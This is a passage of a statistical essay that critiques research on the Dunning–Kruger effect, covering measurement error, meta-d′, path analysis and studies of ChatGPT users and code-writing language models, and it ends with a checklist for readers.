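Jansen and colleagues used each person's test score as the measure of their ability, calling it the "closest approximation of true ability". This brings back the shared error. Bad luck lowers a person's score, so that person counts in the model as less able and therefore as a worse judge.

Luck particularly affects low scores on this test, where blind guessing gives an average score of 4. Anyone who scores lower was either unlucky or misled by tempting wrong answers. Gignac estimates that reliability falls to about 0.40 at the extremes of the distribution, compared with an estimated 0.60 for the grammar test as a whole.

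A simple calculation shows how this bends the line. Suppose everyone knows some share of the grammar answers and guesses the rest at random, and choose the spread of knowledge that reproduces the real average and standard deviation. People with a given score would then have the following averages on an equivalent test:

| Score on the grammar test | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
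| Expected score on an equivalent test | 5.7 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 13.9 |

Expected scores rise by about 0.3 for each extra point between 0 and 4, but by about 0.7 between 12 and 16. If everyone estimated their skill by the same rule, without noticing their luck, a plot of their estimates against their scores would bend in the same way. Given how slowly estimates rose with scores in the grammar study, luck in guessing would produce roughly a quarter of the bend the researchers found.

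By this calculation, luck contributes to the curve but doesn't explain most of it. Luck's share would be larger if some participants had answered everything at random, which is a risk when people do online tasks for a few dollars. It would be smaller if many low scorers had been misled rather than unlucky, which would support Kruger and Dunning. Dawson and de Meza grouped people by their self-estimates, using what appear to be the same data, but this wouldn't settle the question because noise in the estimates can then bias the result.

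Differences in prior beliefs, rather than luck, could also produce this result. The model gives everyone the same prior, and a stronger prior flattens the line much as a higher error rate does. If low scorers hold firmer beliefs about their ability, or expect to do better than their past results justify, fitting the model could make them appear less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than they are.

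The data are public, so researchers could check most of this without running a new experiment. They could estimate each person's skill from the pattern of answers, allowing for guesses, and let the error rate depend on that skill instead of on the score. Participants also estimated their scores before the test. The published analysis didn't use those estimates, but researchers could use each person's estimate in place of the common prior. They could then refit both versions without anyone who scored 6 or lower to see whether the result depends on people who scored near chance.

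It would also help to simulate thousands of populations in which everyone has the same error rate and luck makes scores differ from skill, then fit both versions to each. If χ² values as high as the published 37 turned up regularly, that figure would be no evidence of a difference in insight. If simulated values rarely exceeded 10, luck alone could not account for the result.

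## Measuring insight without using the gap

Jansen and colleagues had one overall guess from each person after the test, and had to infer from it how well people judged each answer. Researchers can instead ask people how sure they are of every answer. Researchers can also change what people know and see whether their self-estimates improve.

### What one guess leaves out

Suppose two students each get 12 out of 20 questions right and guess that they got 12. One knows exactly which answers were wrong. The other has no idea how she did and picks 12 because it is a little more than half. Both have a gap of zero, but only the first has any insight. A third student who also gets 12 might recognize every mistake but still claim 15 because he doesn't like to admit to 12, which gives him a gap of +3 despite his perfect insight.

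An overall guess combines what people can tell about their answers with what they believe about themselves in general and what they are willing to admit. Confidence ratings for each answer help separate these. If a person rates 90 answers, we can check whether their confidence is higher on the ones they got right.

### Sensitivity, efficiency and bias

Psychologists call judgments about one's own thinking metacognition. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Efficiency is how good that separation is given the information the person had. Bias is a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings.

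The usual calculation, which McIntosh and colleagues describe in their 2022 report, starts with how well the person does on the task itself. In a puzzle with two possible answers, one on the left and one on the right,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the person chooses left when left is correct, and F is how often they choose left when right is correct. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Someone who gets 84% right on each side has an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.16. These convert to about +1 and −1, a difference of 2, which is d′.

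Sensitivity is measured by meta-d′, which is in the same units as d′. It is the d′ we would expect from someone who gave the same pattern of confidence ratings and based them on all the information behind their answers. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. Bias is the midpoint between the person's average confidence when right and their average confidence when wrong. Weighting the two equally stops people from getting a high figure just because they have more right answers.

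Here are two invented people who rate their confidence from 1 to 4:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 69% |
| d′ | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (meta-d′) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Efficiency | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Average confidence over all answers | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Ben is much worse than Ann at telling his right answers from his wrong ones, but his efficiency is the same as hers. He had weaker evidence about the puzzles and used it as well as she used hers.

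### Pointing at dots

In *Wise Up*, McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to two simple tasks: pointing at a dot and recalling its position after a delay. They measured people's skill in one block of trials. In a second block, people said after every trial whether they had hit the target. Less skilled people judged their hits and misses less well, as the dual-burden account predicts, but this difference contributed little to the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

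In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone succeeded equally often. Less skilled people still had poorer insight, but the pattern disappeared. Poor insight alone therefore does not make people overestimate themselves.

We can see why by supposing that people are equally likely to misjudge a hit or a miss. Someone who hits the target on 10 of 20 trials and misjudges 20% of all trials will count 8 real hits and 2 misses as hits, or 10 in total. Someone who misjudges 40% will count 6 hits and 4 misses, also 10. But if both hit the target only 5 times, the first will count 7 hits and the second 9. Poor insight doesn't change the total when people hit the target half the time, but it adds to overestimation when they do badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that insight is irrelevant in the usual plot, where low scorers do badly by definition.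 McIntosh and his colleagues concluded that differences in insight can contribute to the pattern but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### The matrix puzzles

The 2022 study by McIntosh and colleagues used a task closer to Kruger and Dunning's. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data. They analyzed data from 151 students and graduates, mostly from Edinburgh University. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two shapes completed it.

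Participants first solved 48 baseline puzzles, which measured their skill, and then 90 test puzzles. Using separate puzzles kept shared error out of the results. After each test puzzle, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on a scale where 0 meant random guessing and 100 meant a perfect score.

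The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, with skill correlating −0.57 with the gap for rank and −0.43 with the gap for score. But in the plot for scores, high scorers underestimated themselves by more than low scorers overestimated themselves, the opposite of the asymmetry in Kruger and Dunning's plot. The average score was 77.5 and the average guess was 62.4. Participants had averaged 55.8 on the baseline puzzles, so they may not have allowed for how much they had improved with practice.

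The measures of insight correlated with performance as follows:

| | With d′ on the test puzzles | With skill on the baseline puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Efficiency | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Low performers were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, but no less efficient. They also gave lower confidence ratings than high performers.

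Efficiency has d′ in its denominator, so if someone's d′ is too high by luck, their efficiency comes out too low. This could hide a positive relationship between the two. Scores on the baseline puzzles don't share that luck, and their correlation with efficiency was almost the same, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.05. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely. Efficiency is still unreliable when d′ is near zero, and six people had such extreme values for this reason that the researchers left them out of this analysis.

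In the weak version of the dual-burden account, solving a problem and judging the solution draw on the same information. McIntosh and his colleagues' results contradict only the strong version, in which skilled people are also better at the judging itself. They regard the weak version as true but uninteresting, because anyone who doesn't know the answer can hardly know whether they got it right.

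Kruger and Dunning's writing supports both readings. They say that the skills behind competence are often the same skills needed to evaluate it, which sounds like a claim about the process of judging. But their standard example, that recognizing a correct sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one, fits the weak version. If two abilities depend on the same knowledge, they should rise and fall together, and efficiency should stay about the same.

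### Can the path analysis refute the dual-burden account?

McIntosh and his colleagues also used path analysis to investigate what produced the gap. This method divides the relationship between two variables into routes through other variables. Skill could affect the gap through the performance score or through any of the three measures of insight. The researchers calculated the strength of each route by multiplying the effects along it.

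For estimated rank, the route through performance had a strength of −0.68, and the routes through insight totaled +0.14. Since the pattern is a negative relationship, insight seemed to weaken it slightly. The researchers concluded that their data "refute the dual-burden account".

The performance score is part of the gap, so it affects the gap by definition. Suppose that all 151 participants had known nothing about how they did and had all guessed the 60th percentile. Differences in the gap would then come only from differences in performance. Skill correlated 0.75 with performance, so the route through performance would have had a strength of −0.75 and the routes through insight would have had a strength of zero. Path analysis would attribute the pattern to performance, even though it arose because nobody had any insight.

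McIntosh and his colleagues acknowledge that the gap is calculated by subtracting the score, and they have called the resulting effect a "performance artefact", which they see as a form of regression to the mean. But the strength of this effect mostly reflects how weakly people's estimates follow their performance, which the dual-burden account is meant to explain.

The analysis also assumes that more insight changes everyone's gap in the same direction. Suppose people without insight guess the 60th percentile and people with perfect insight guess correctly. Gaining perfect insight would lower the gap of someone at the 10th percentile by 50 points, but raise the gap of someone at the 90th percentile by 30, from −30 to 0. Averaged over all percentiles, the gap would fall by only about 10 points, although insight determines the size of everyone's gap. If insight varied mainly among the better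 performers, the estimated effect could be positive, as it was in this study.

The routes were hard to separate in the results for estimated scores. In the full model, performance had a strength of −0.17 and insight −0.12. Both effects were in the direction that would produce the pattern, but neither was statistically significant. When the researchers dropped efficiency and bias from the model, the figures became −0.45 and +0.15. Performance and d′ correlated at 0.99, and efficiency is sensitivity divided by d′, so the variables in the full model contained much of the same information.

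A final comparison seemed to favor leaving insight out altogether. The researchers used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better. Removing the two remaining measures of insight from the model for rank lowered the AIC by 2,885, and removing the one remaining measure from the model for scores lowered it by 1,433. The researchers called the improvement "decisive".

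The AIC can only compare models of the same data, and the larger models also had to predict the measures of insight, so these differences are not evidence against insight. With 151 people ranked on each measure, removing one measure lowers the AIC by roughly 1,500 whether or not that measure affects the gap. A valid comparison would keep the measures in both models and set their effect on the gap to zero in one.

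The data are public, so researchers could run a better test without using the gap. They could predict people's self-estimates from performance, sensitivity and the product of the two. If poor insight flattens the line of estimates, the estimates of people with low sensitivity should rise more slowly with performance.

### Less confident, or less confident than they should be?

The confidence ratings contradict the popular idea that incompetent people are more confident than competent people. It is harder to tell whether low performers were too confident for how well they did. The weakest participants in the puzzle study did barely better than chance, yet their average rating was about 2.3, just below the middle of the scale.

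McIntosh and his colleagues argue that this was appropriate because the best performers gave about the same rating to answers they got wrong. They add that some people may use the lowest rating to mean they are sure they are wrong, and so would give a guess a higher rating.

The comparison with top performers' wrong answers is doubtful. Suppose a top performer gets 84 puzzles right and 6 wrong, and rates her confidence as 2 on 12 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. She is right on 75% of the answers she rates 2, while a person near chance is right on about half of the answers he rates 2, so she has better reason for the same rating. To find out who is overconfident, researchers would need ratings with a definite meaning, such as the percentage chance of being right.

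The correlation between bias and performance doesn't settle this either. Skilled and unskilled participants were about equally confident when they were wrong, and the skilled were more confident when they were right. In the invented example, Ann's bias is higher than Ben's only because she is more confident when she is right. So skilled people can have a higher bias simply because their sensitivity is better.

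The same applies to the larger study in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026). In January 2022, 537 UK adults judged whether 30 statements, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses", were true. The statements covered viruses, disease and probability. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from "not at all confident" to "very confident". Bias rose with knowledge (correlation 0.26). On the fitted line, it rose from 2.0 for someone who got 28% of the answers right to 2.7 for someone who got 97% right.

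People with more skeptical views about Covid tended to know slightly less and be slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12 with bias). This is evidence against the claim that skeptics were unusually sure of their scientific knowledge, although only 4% of the sample leaned toward skepticism overall. But a person who guesses on a true-or-false test gets about 50% right, so someone who scored 28% and was "a little confident" was probably still too confident.

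Low performers may not always give low ratings. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster by Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), 383 undergraduates judged each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in their right and wrong answers alike. Their sensitivity was again poor, but their ratings were high instead of low. The difference may come from the tasks. People often know when they haven't solved a puzzle, whereas a grammatical mistake can sound natural to the person who makes it.

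In *Unskilled and unaware*, 653 students estimated their exam scores and then rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5. The bottom quartile averaged 3.2 and the top quartile 3.9. But low performers were more confident the further their estimates were from their scores, while high performers were less confident the further off they were. The researchers took this as support for Kruger and Dunning.

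A simpler explanation could account for both results. In every quartile, students who guessed higher were more confident in their guess. Nearly all errors in the bottom quartile were overestimates, so the largest errors came mostly from the highest guesses. In the top quartile, where most errors were underestimates, larger errors tended to come from lower guesses. Confidence could therefore rise with error in the bottom quartile and fall with it in the top simply because it rose with the guess. If so, the measure still depends on the gap between guess and score, though it seemed to avoid it.

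### Grading other people's answers

Kruger and Dunning tested more directly whether unskilled people can recognize good answers. Four to six weeks after the 1999 grammar study, they invited back the 17 students in the bottom quartile and the 19 in the top. All of them came, and each graded five tests that other students had taken.

The grades the top quartile gave correlated with the real scores at an average of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quartile. Over the five tests, the top quartile's grades were wrong by a total of 9.2 points and the bottom quartile's by 17.4. Regression to the mean can't produce this difference. Luck had helped to sort the students, so the two groups' real skills were closer together than their scores, which should have made their grading more alike.

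The result is good evidence that people with poor grammar are worse at judging answers about grammar. This is less surprising than it looks, because grading someone else's grammar test also requires knowing grammar. The result also doesn't show that poor judgment makes people overrate themselves, since the grades they give could be too high or too low.

Afterward, the students looked at their own tests again and gave new self-estimates. The top quartile raised its estimates of its rank, as we would expect if these students had learned that others did worse than they had assumed. The bottom quartile's estimates did not fall, and if anything rose slightly. Regression is a poor explanation here too, because if the original estimates partly reflected luck on the day, the top students' estimates should have fallen. But no group gave new estimates without grading anything, so we can't tell how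 much of the change came from seeing other people's tests and how much from a second look at their own.

### Teaching people to see their mistakes

The strongest experiment in the 1999 paper had a control group. In it, 140 students worked on card puzzles that required them to test a rule, such as that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. If the cards show A, 7, B and 4, the right choice is to turn over A and 4.

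After the students had taken the test and estimated their results, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of them a short lesson in the logic of such problems. The others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. All of them then went through their own tests, marked each answer as right or wrong, and estimated their results again. The bottom quartile had solved an average of 0.3 out of 10 puzzles and stood at the 13th percentile. Its estimates changed as follows:

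| Bottom quartile | Guessed correct answers | Guessed percentile, test | Guessed percentile, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (19 students) | 5.3, then 1.0 | 51, then 32 | 55, then 44 |
| Untrained (18 students) | 5.8, then 6.3 | 55, no real change | 55, no real change |

On average, the trained students in this quartile correctly judged whether their answers were right on 9.3 of the 10 puzzles, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The untrained students did worse than the 5 expected from random guessing because they mistook most of their wrong answers for right ones. A single misunderstanding of the rules could have caused errors on all ten puzzles, and a ten-minute lesson could correct it.

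Regression could have distorted the logic experiment if Kruger and Dunning had given students a new test after the lesson. Krueger and Mueller, quoted by Replication Index, argued that extreme scorers move toward the average when they retake a test. With a reliability of 0.60, the bottom quartile's overestimate in the grammar study would have fallen from 3.7 points to about 2.1 on a second test without any training. Kruger and Dunning avoided this problem in the logic experiment by keeping the original scores, and the control group's scores were equally extreme.

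The lesson therefore caused the improvement. Kruger and Dunning thought this ruled out regression as an explanation of the pattern. It does rule out the idea that low scorers already knew their skill and were merely unlucky. But the result is consistent with the noise-plus-bias account, which also predicts that people with better evidence will make better estimates. A lesson in how to solve the puzzles provides such evidence, much like an answer key, which lets almost anyone find their mistakes.

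Kruger and Dunning also argued that poor metacognitive skill was the link between low performance and inflated self-estimates. They measured that skill by the number of answers a student correctly marked as right or wrong, and found that it predicted overestimation even among students with the same test score. In the bottom quartile, however, this finding is nearly circular. If all ten answers are wrong, every answer a student marks as right adds one to her estimated score and subtracts one from her metacognitive score, so the two must add up to 10. The actual averages add up to 9.8 for the untrained students and 10.3 for the trained. The replication in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* found no such link for any variable it tested.

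### Feedback on political knowledge

People can know their score without understanding their mistakes. *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much* (Hall and Smith, 2026) looked at whether an objective test makes people more modest about their knowledge of politics. The study used data from 1,985 students over 11 semesters of an introductory politics course, from 2018 to 2023 (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*).

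The students answered 42 questions about American government and rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they felt able to run a presidential campaign. They could do either task first. About a third started with the test, and they rated themselves no lower than the other students did. Hall and Smith's explanation is that there was little overconfidence to correct. The average test score was only about 60%, but the average self-rating was modest too.

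The students chose the order themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result was consistent over five years, and it suggests that just taking a test does little to change how people rate their general knowledge.

The evidence that the Dunning–Kruger pattern was absent is weaker. Hall and Smith divided the students into fifths by test score and again by self-rating, then subtracted one position from the other. They also compared the two measures in standard deviations from the average. The average gap was close to zero by both methods, as it would be in almost any group. When the fifths are equal in size, the average position is 3 on both measures, so the average difference is zero even if every student is wildly overconfident. Standardized scores and ratings each average zero by definition, so their average difference is zero too. An average over everyone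 also can't show a difference between low and high scorers.

Hall and Smith suggest that people are more modest about a whole subject than about a test they have just taken. This is plausible, and PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* describes another study in which people overestimated their performance on a political test, and the lowest scorers did so the most. But that study relied on the gap between estimated and actual performance, so noise and general optimism could have produced its result. A stronger test would randomly assign people to rate either their general knowledge or their test performance, and ask both groups how likely each of their answers was to be right.

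## Applying the checks to published claims

Readers can apply most of these checks to a published study without its raw data, because papers usually report the averages, standard deviations and correlations used in the formulas. The four claims below concern a Covid quiz, autistic employees, people using a chatbot, and language models that write code.

### A quiz about Covid-19

Claessens and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise in the Era of COVID-19*, tested whether unqualified people know how limited their skills are. Participants answered a multiple-choice quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of 10. The abstract reports 2,487 participants, while McIntosh and colleagues describe 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quartile got about 35% of the quiz right and the top quartile about 55%. Self-ratings averaged 6.88 and were unrelated to actual knowledge.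 If we read 6.88 as 69%, the bottom quartile overestimated itself by 34 percentage points and the top quartile by 14.

Noise and bias would produce exactly this difference. When self-estimates are unrelated to knowledge, the gap shrinks by one point for each extra point of score. The two quartiles' scores differed by 20 points, and so did their gaps.

The size of the gaps between ratings and scores means very little, because someone who rates their knowledge at 7 out of 10 isn't predicting a score of 70% on a particular quiz. On an easier quiz, the same ratings could have been underestimates.

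The quiz may also have been unreliable. If scores were roughly normally distributed, a 20-point gap between the top and bottom quartile averages implies a standard deviation of about 8 points, and luck alone would produce that much spread on a quiz of 40 equally hard questions. Self-ratings can't track scores that are mostly luck. But the scores reflected more than luck, since low scorers had less education and relied more on mass media and social networks.

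Participants also rated how certain they were of each answer on a four-point scale. The poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the least knowledgeable people were appropriately unconfident and so did not really overestimate their knowledge. The ratings show that people had some sense of how much they knew, which the single rating out of 10 missed. But the steps on the scale have no fixed meaning, so the ratings can't establish whether low scorers were unconfident enough.

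We can still conclude that the overall rating was useless as a measure of knowledge for everyone, including the top quartile. But this isn't evidence that ignorant people have less insight than knowledgeable people, and it doesn't support the abstract's recommendation that regulators and media should limit the spread of misinformation.

*Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, another study of beliefs about disease, reports a result that is harder to explain by noise and bias. People's ratings of their own knowledge fell as their accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.29 for Covid-19 and −0.40 for the common cold. Regression to the mean can flatten the relationship between self-ratings and accuracy but doesn't make it negative. Something must have moved the two in opposite directions. The cause could have been poor insight, or a habit of choosing high answers on every scale,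 which would raise self-ratings and could also lower accuracy by leading people to endorse false statements.

### Autistic and non-autistic employees

In *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025), Hartman, Glassman and Hartman gave 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults six problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants then guessed how many problems they had solved. Hartman and colleagues plotted guesses and scores separately for people who had solved 0–1, 2–4 and 5–6 problems. Among the lowest scorers, autistic participants overestimated themselves less than non-autistic participants did.

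The researchers argue that this can't be an artifact, because "otherwise the magnitude of misestimates would be the same in both groups". But noise and bias can produce different gaps in different groups. The expected gap at a given score depends on the group's average gap, its average score, the test's reliability and b (the rise in estimates for each point of skill).

Suppose there is no general optimism, so each group's average gap is zero. In the first four groups below, everyone also knows their own skill exactly.

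| Group | Expected gap at a score of 40 |
|---|---|
| Average score 50, standard deviation 10, reliability 0.8 | +2.0 |
| The same, but with reliability 0.5 | +5.0 |
| The same as the first, but with an average score of 60 | +4.0 |
| The same average and luck as the first, but with a standard deviation of 7 | +4.1 |
| The same as the first, but with b at 0.5, which narrows the spread of estimates | +6.0 |

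We can check whether the autistic and non-autistic groups differed in these ways. Their scores had the same standard deviation, 2.1, and KR-21 gives a reliability of about 0.80 for both. The estimates had similar standard deviations, 1.70 and 1.59. The main text doesn't give the slope of estimates on scores for each group, but we can recover it from the standard deviations of the estimates (E), scores (P) and gaps:

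Cov(E, P) = ½ [Var(E) + Var(P) − Var(gap)]

Dividing by Var(P) gives slopes of 0.34 for the autistic group and 0.32 for the non-autistic group, which are practically identical.

Autistic participants solved 3.4 problems on average and non-autistic participants 2.7, and their average gaps were +0.75 and +1.85. Since the gap shrinks by about two-thirds of a point for each extra problem solved, the difference in scores accounts for almost half a point of the 1.1-point difference in gaps. The remaining 0.6 points are the difference in gaps between autistic and non-autistic people with the same score. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 1.2, so the evidence is borderline. Hartman and colleagues report a much clearer result for diagnosis (p = 0.001), but we get almost the same test statistic when we test the full 1.1-point difference, so their test doesn't seem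 to adjust for the difference in scores.

The researchers also tested whether the difference between the groups depended on score and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.78). If the difference is real, autistic participants gave lower self-estimates at every score level, which made low scorers more accurate and high scorers less accurate. This would be lower optimism overall rather than a weaker Dunning–Kruger pattern. The study does not support the claim that autistic participants were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because participants did not rate individual answers.

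### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* that the Dunning–Kruger effect "ceased to exist" when people used AI. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) to answer the 20 logic questions from Jansen and colleagues' study, then estimated how many they had got right.

The familiar pattern still appeared, with average overestimates of 4.5, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7 points from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. The groups were uneven in size, with 110 people in the lowest and 22 in the highest, because so many people had the same score. Everyone in the top three groups scored exactly 14, 15 or 16.

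A tool that raises and compresses scores can weaken the pattern without changing anyone's insight. Suppose the people in the worked example get a tool that adds 20 points to the average score and halves the differences in skill between them. If everyone raises their guess by 20, the guesses differ as much as before while the skills differ half as much, so b doubles from 0.5 to 1. The gaps at the two ends change from +15.6 and +0.4 to +12.0 and +4.0. The remaining tilt comes entirely from luck, which now makes up half the variance in scores.

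The second study included its own comparison group and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates:

| | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Average score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Correlation between estimates and scores | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Slope of the gap | −0.56 | −0.71 |

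We can calculate the slopes in the last row from the three rows above it. The difference between the slopes could easily be due to chance. With normally distributed scores, these slopes would make the gaps in the bottom and top quartiles differ by about 3.5 points with ChatGPT and 6.5 without. About two-thirds of the reduction from 6.5 to 3.5 comes from the narrower spread of scores with ChatGPT.

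Fernandes and colleagues base their claim on a statistical model with a term for "metacognitive noise". A value above 1 means estimates rise too slowly with skill. The value was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it, and the latter was not clearly different from 1. But everyone in a group shares the same value, so the term measures how regressive the group's estimates are and can't show whether low performers have less insight than high performers. The model also infers each person's skill partly from their self-estimate, so a higher self-estimate raises a person's inferred skill.

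The confidence ratings for individual answers are a more direct check. The researchers calculated how often a person's confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. The average was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, and the figure had no clear relationship with performance in either group. Twenty answers per person is too few to measure this well, but there is no sign of a skill-related difference in insight that ChatGPT could have removed.

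In the second study, people using ChatGPT scored higher than people without it but overestimated themselves by almost the same amount, 3.8 points compared with 3.9. That result doesn't support Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study did find more overestimation than in Jansen and colleagues' sample, but that sample came from a separate, earlier study. The comparison in the second study is also imperfect, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without ChatGPT and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

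### Language models that write code

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six language models for the effect using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions per language. Actual performance was the share of correct answers. The researchers measured self-assessed performance in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, it chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into ratings with Elo, a system for ranking chess players, and TrueSkill, a similar method, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

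One study measured language models' overconfidence as self-assessed minus actual performance, and compared it across programming languages and across models. Overconfidence was greatest in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog, and in weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3.

Luck can't explain much of this pattern. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation due to luck is 11 percentage points on a 20-question test, but only 5.3 points with 90 questions and 1.6 with 1,000. If measured accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 15 points, reliability would be 0.88 with 90 questions per language and 0.99 with 1,000.

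Large test sets do not make estimates less regressive, however. Suppose stated confidence rises by 0.3 points for each point of true accuracy. Even if measured accuracy has a reliability of 0.99, the gap (stated confidence minus measured accuracy) falls by 0.7 points for each extra point of measured accuracy.

The relative measure has another problem. In an ordinary Elo system, one question gains whatever another loses, so the average rating doesn't depend on how many questions the model can answer. If the researchers rescaled each model's ratings separately, as their description suggests, the average tends to fall somewhere in the middle of the scale for both good and bad models. Strong models will then look underconfident and weak ones overconfident. The rescaling could therefore have created the underconfidence in strong models that the researchers say only the relative measure reveals.

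Their correlations are also inconclusive. The text defines overestimation as self-assessed minus actual performance, but the tables label it as absolute minus relative confidence. The reported correlation between overestimation and actual performance is +0.775. Under the text's definition, this would mean that overestimation increases with performance, the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The tables also give the same correlations and p-values for 37 languages as for six models. With only six models, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, not the 0.00000002 in the table.

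Grouping languages by popularity is better, because chance variation in the test scores doesn't affect a language's rank on GitHub. But the researchers' table correlates popularity with confidence, not with the gap between confidence and performance. The researchers have released their questions and predictions, so others could test insight directly by comparing confidence on right and wrong answers within each language.

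The models' confidence did change less than their accuracy from one programming language to another, so a programmer working in COBOL should trust their stated confidence less than one working in Python. The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical, and their results don't rule that out.

### A checklist

1. Find out exactly what people estimated. A rating of general knowledge or an Elo rating isn't a predicted score, so subtracting a score from it gives a gap of no definite size.
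2. Check that the tables and the text define the gap in the same way, and that its sign fits the claim.
3. Calculate the slope of estimates on scores by multiplying their correlation by the standard deviation of the estimates and dividing by that of the scores. If the correlation is missing, the standard deviation of the gap may supply it.
4. Compare that slope with the test's reliability. If it is well below, luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but regressive estimates remain possible.
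5. Before comparing groups, check whether their average scores, spreads and reliabilities differ. Then compare people with the same score and test whether the slopes differ.
6. If a tool or a lesson changed the spread of scores, don't rely on the gaps between quartiles.
7. Look for confidence ratings on individual answers, a second test, or a way of grouping people that doesn't use the score.
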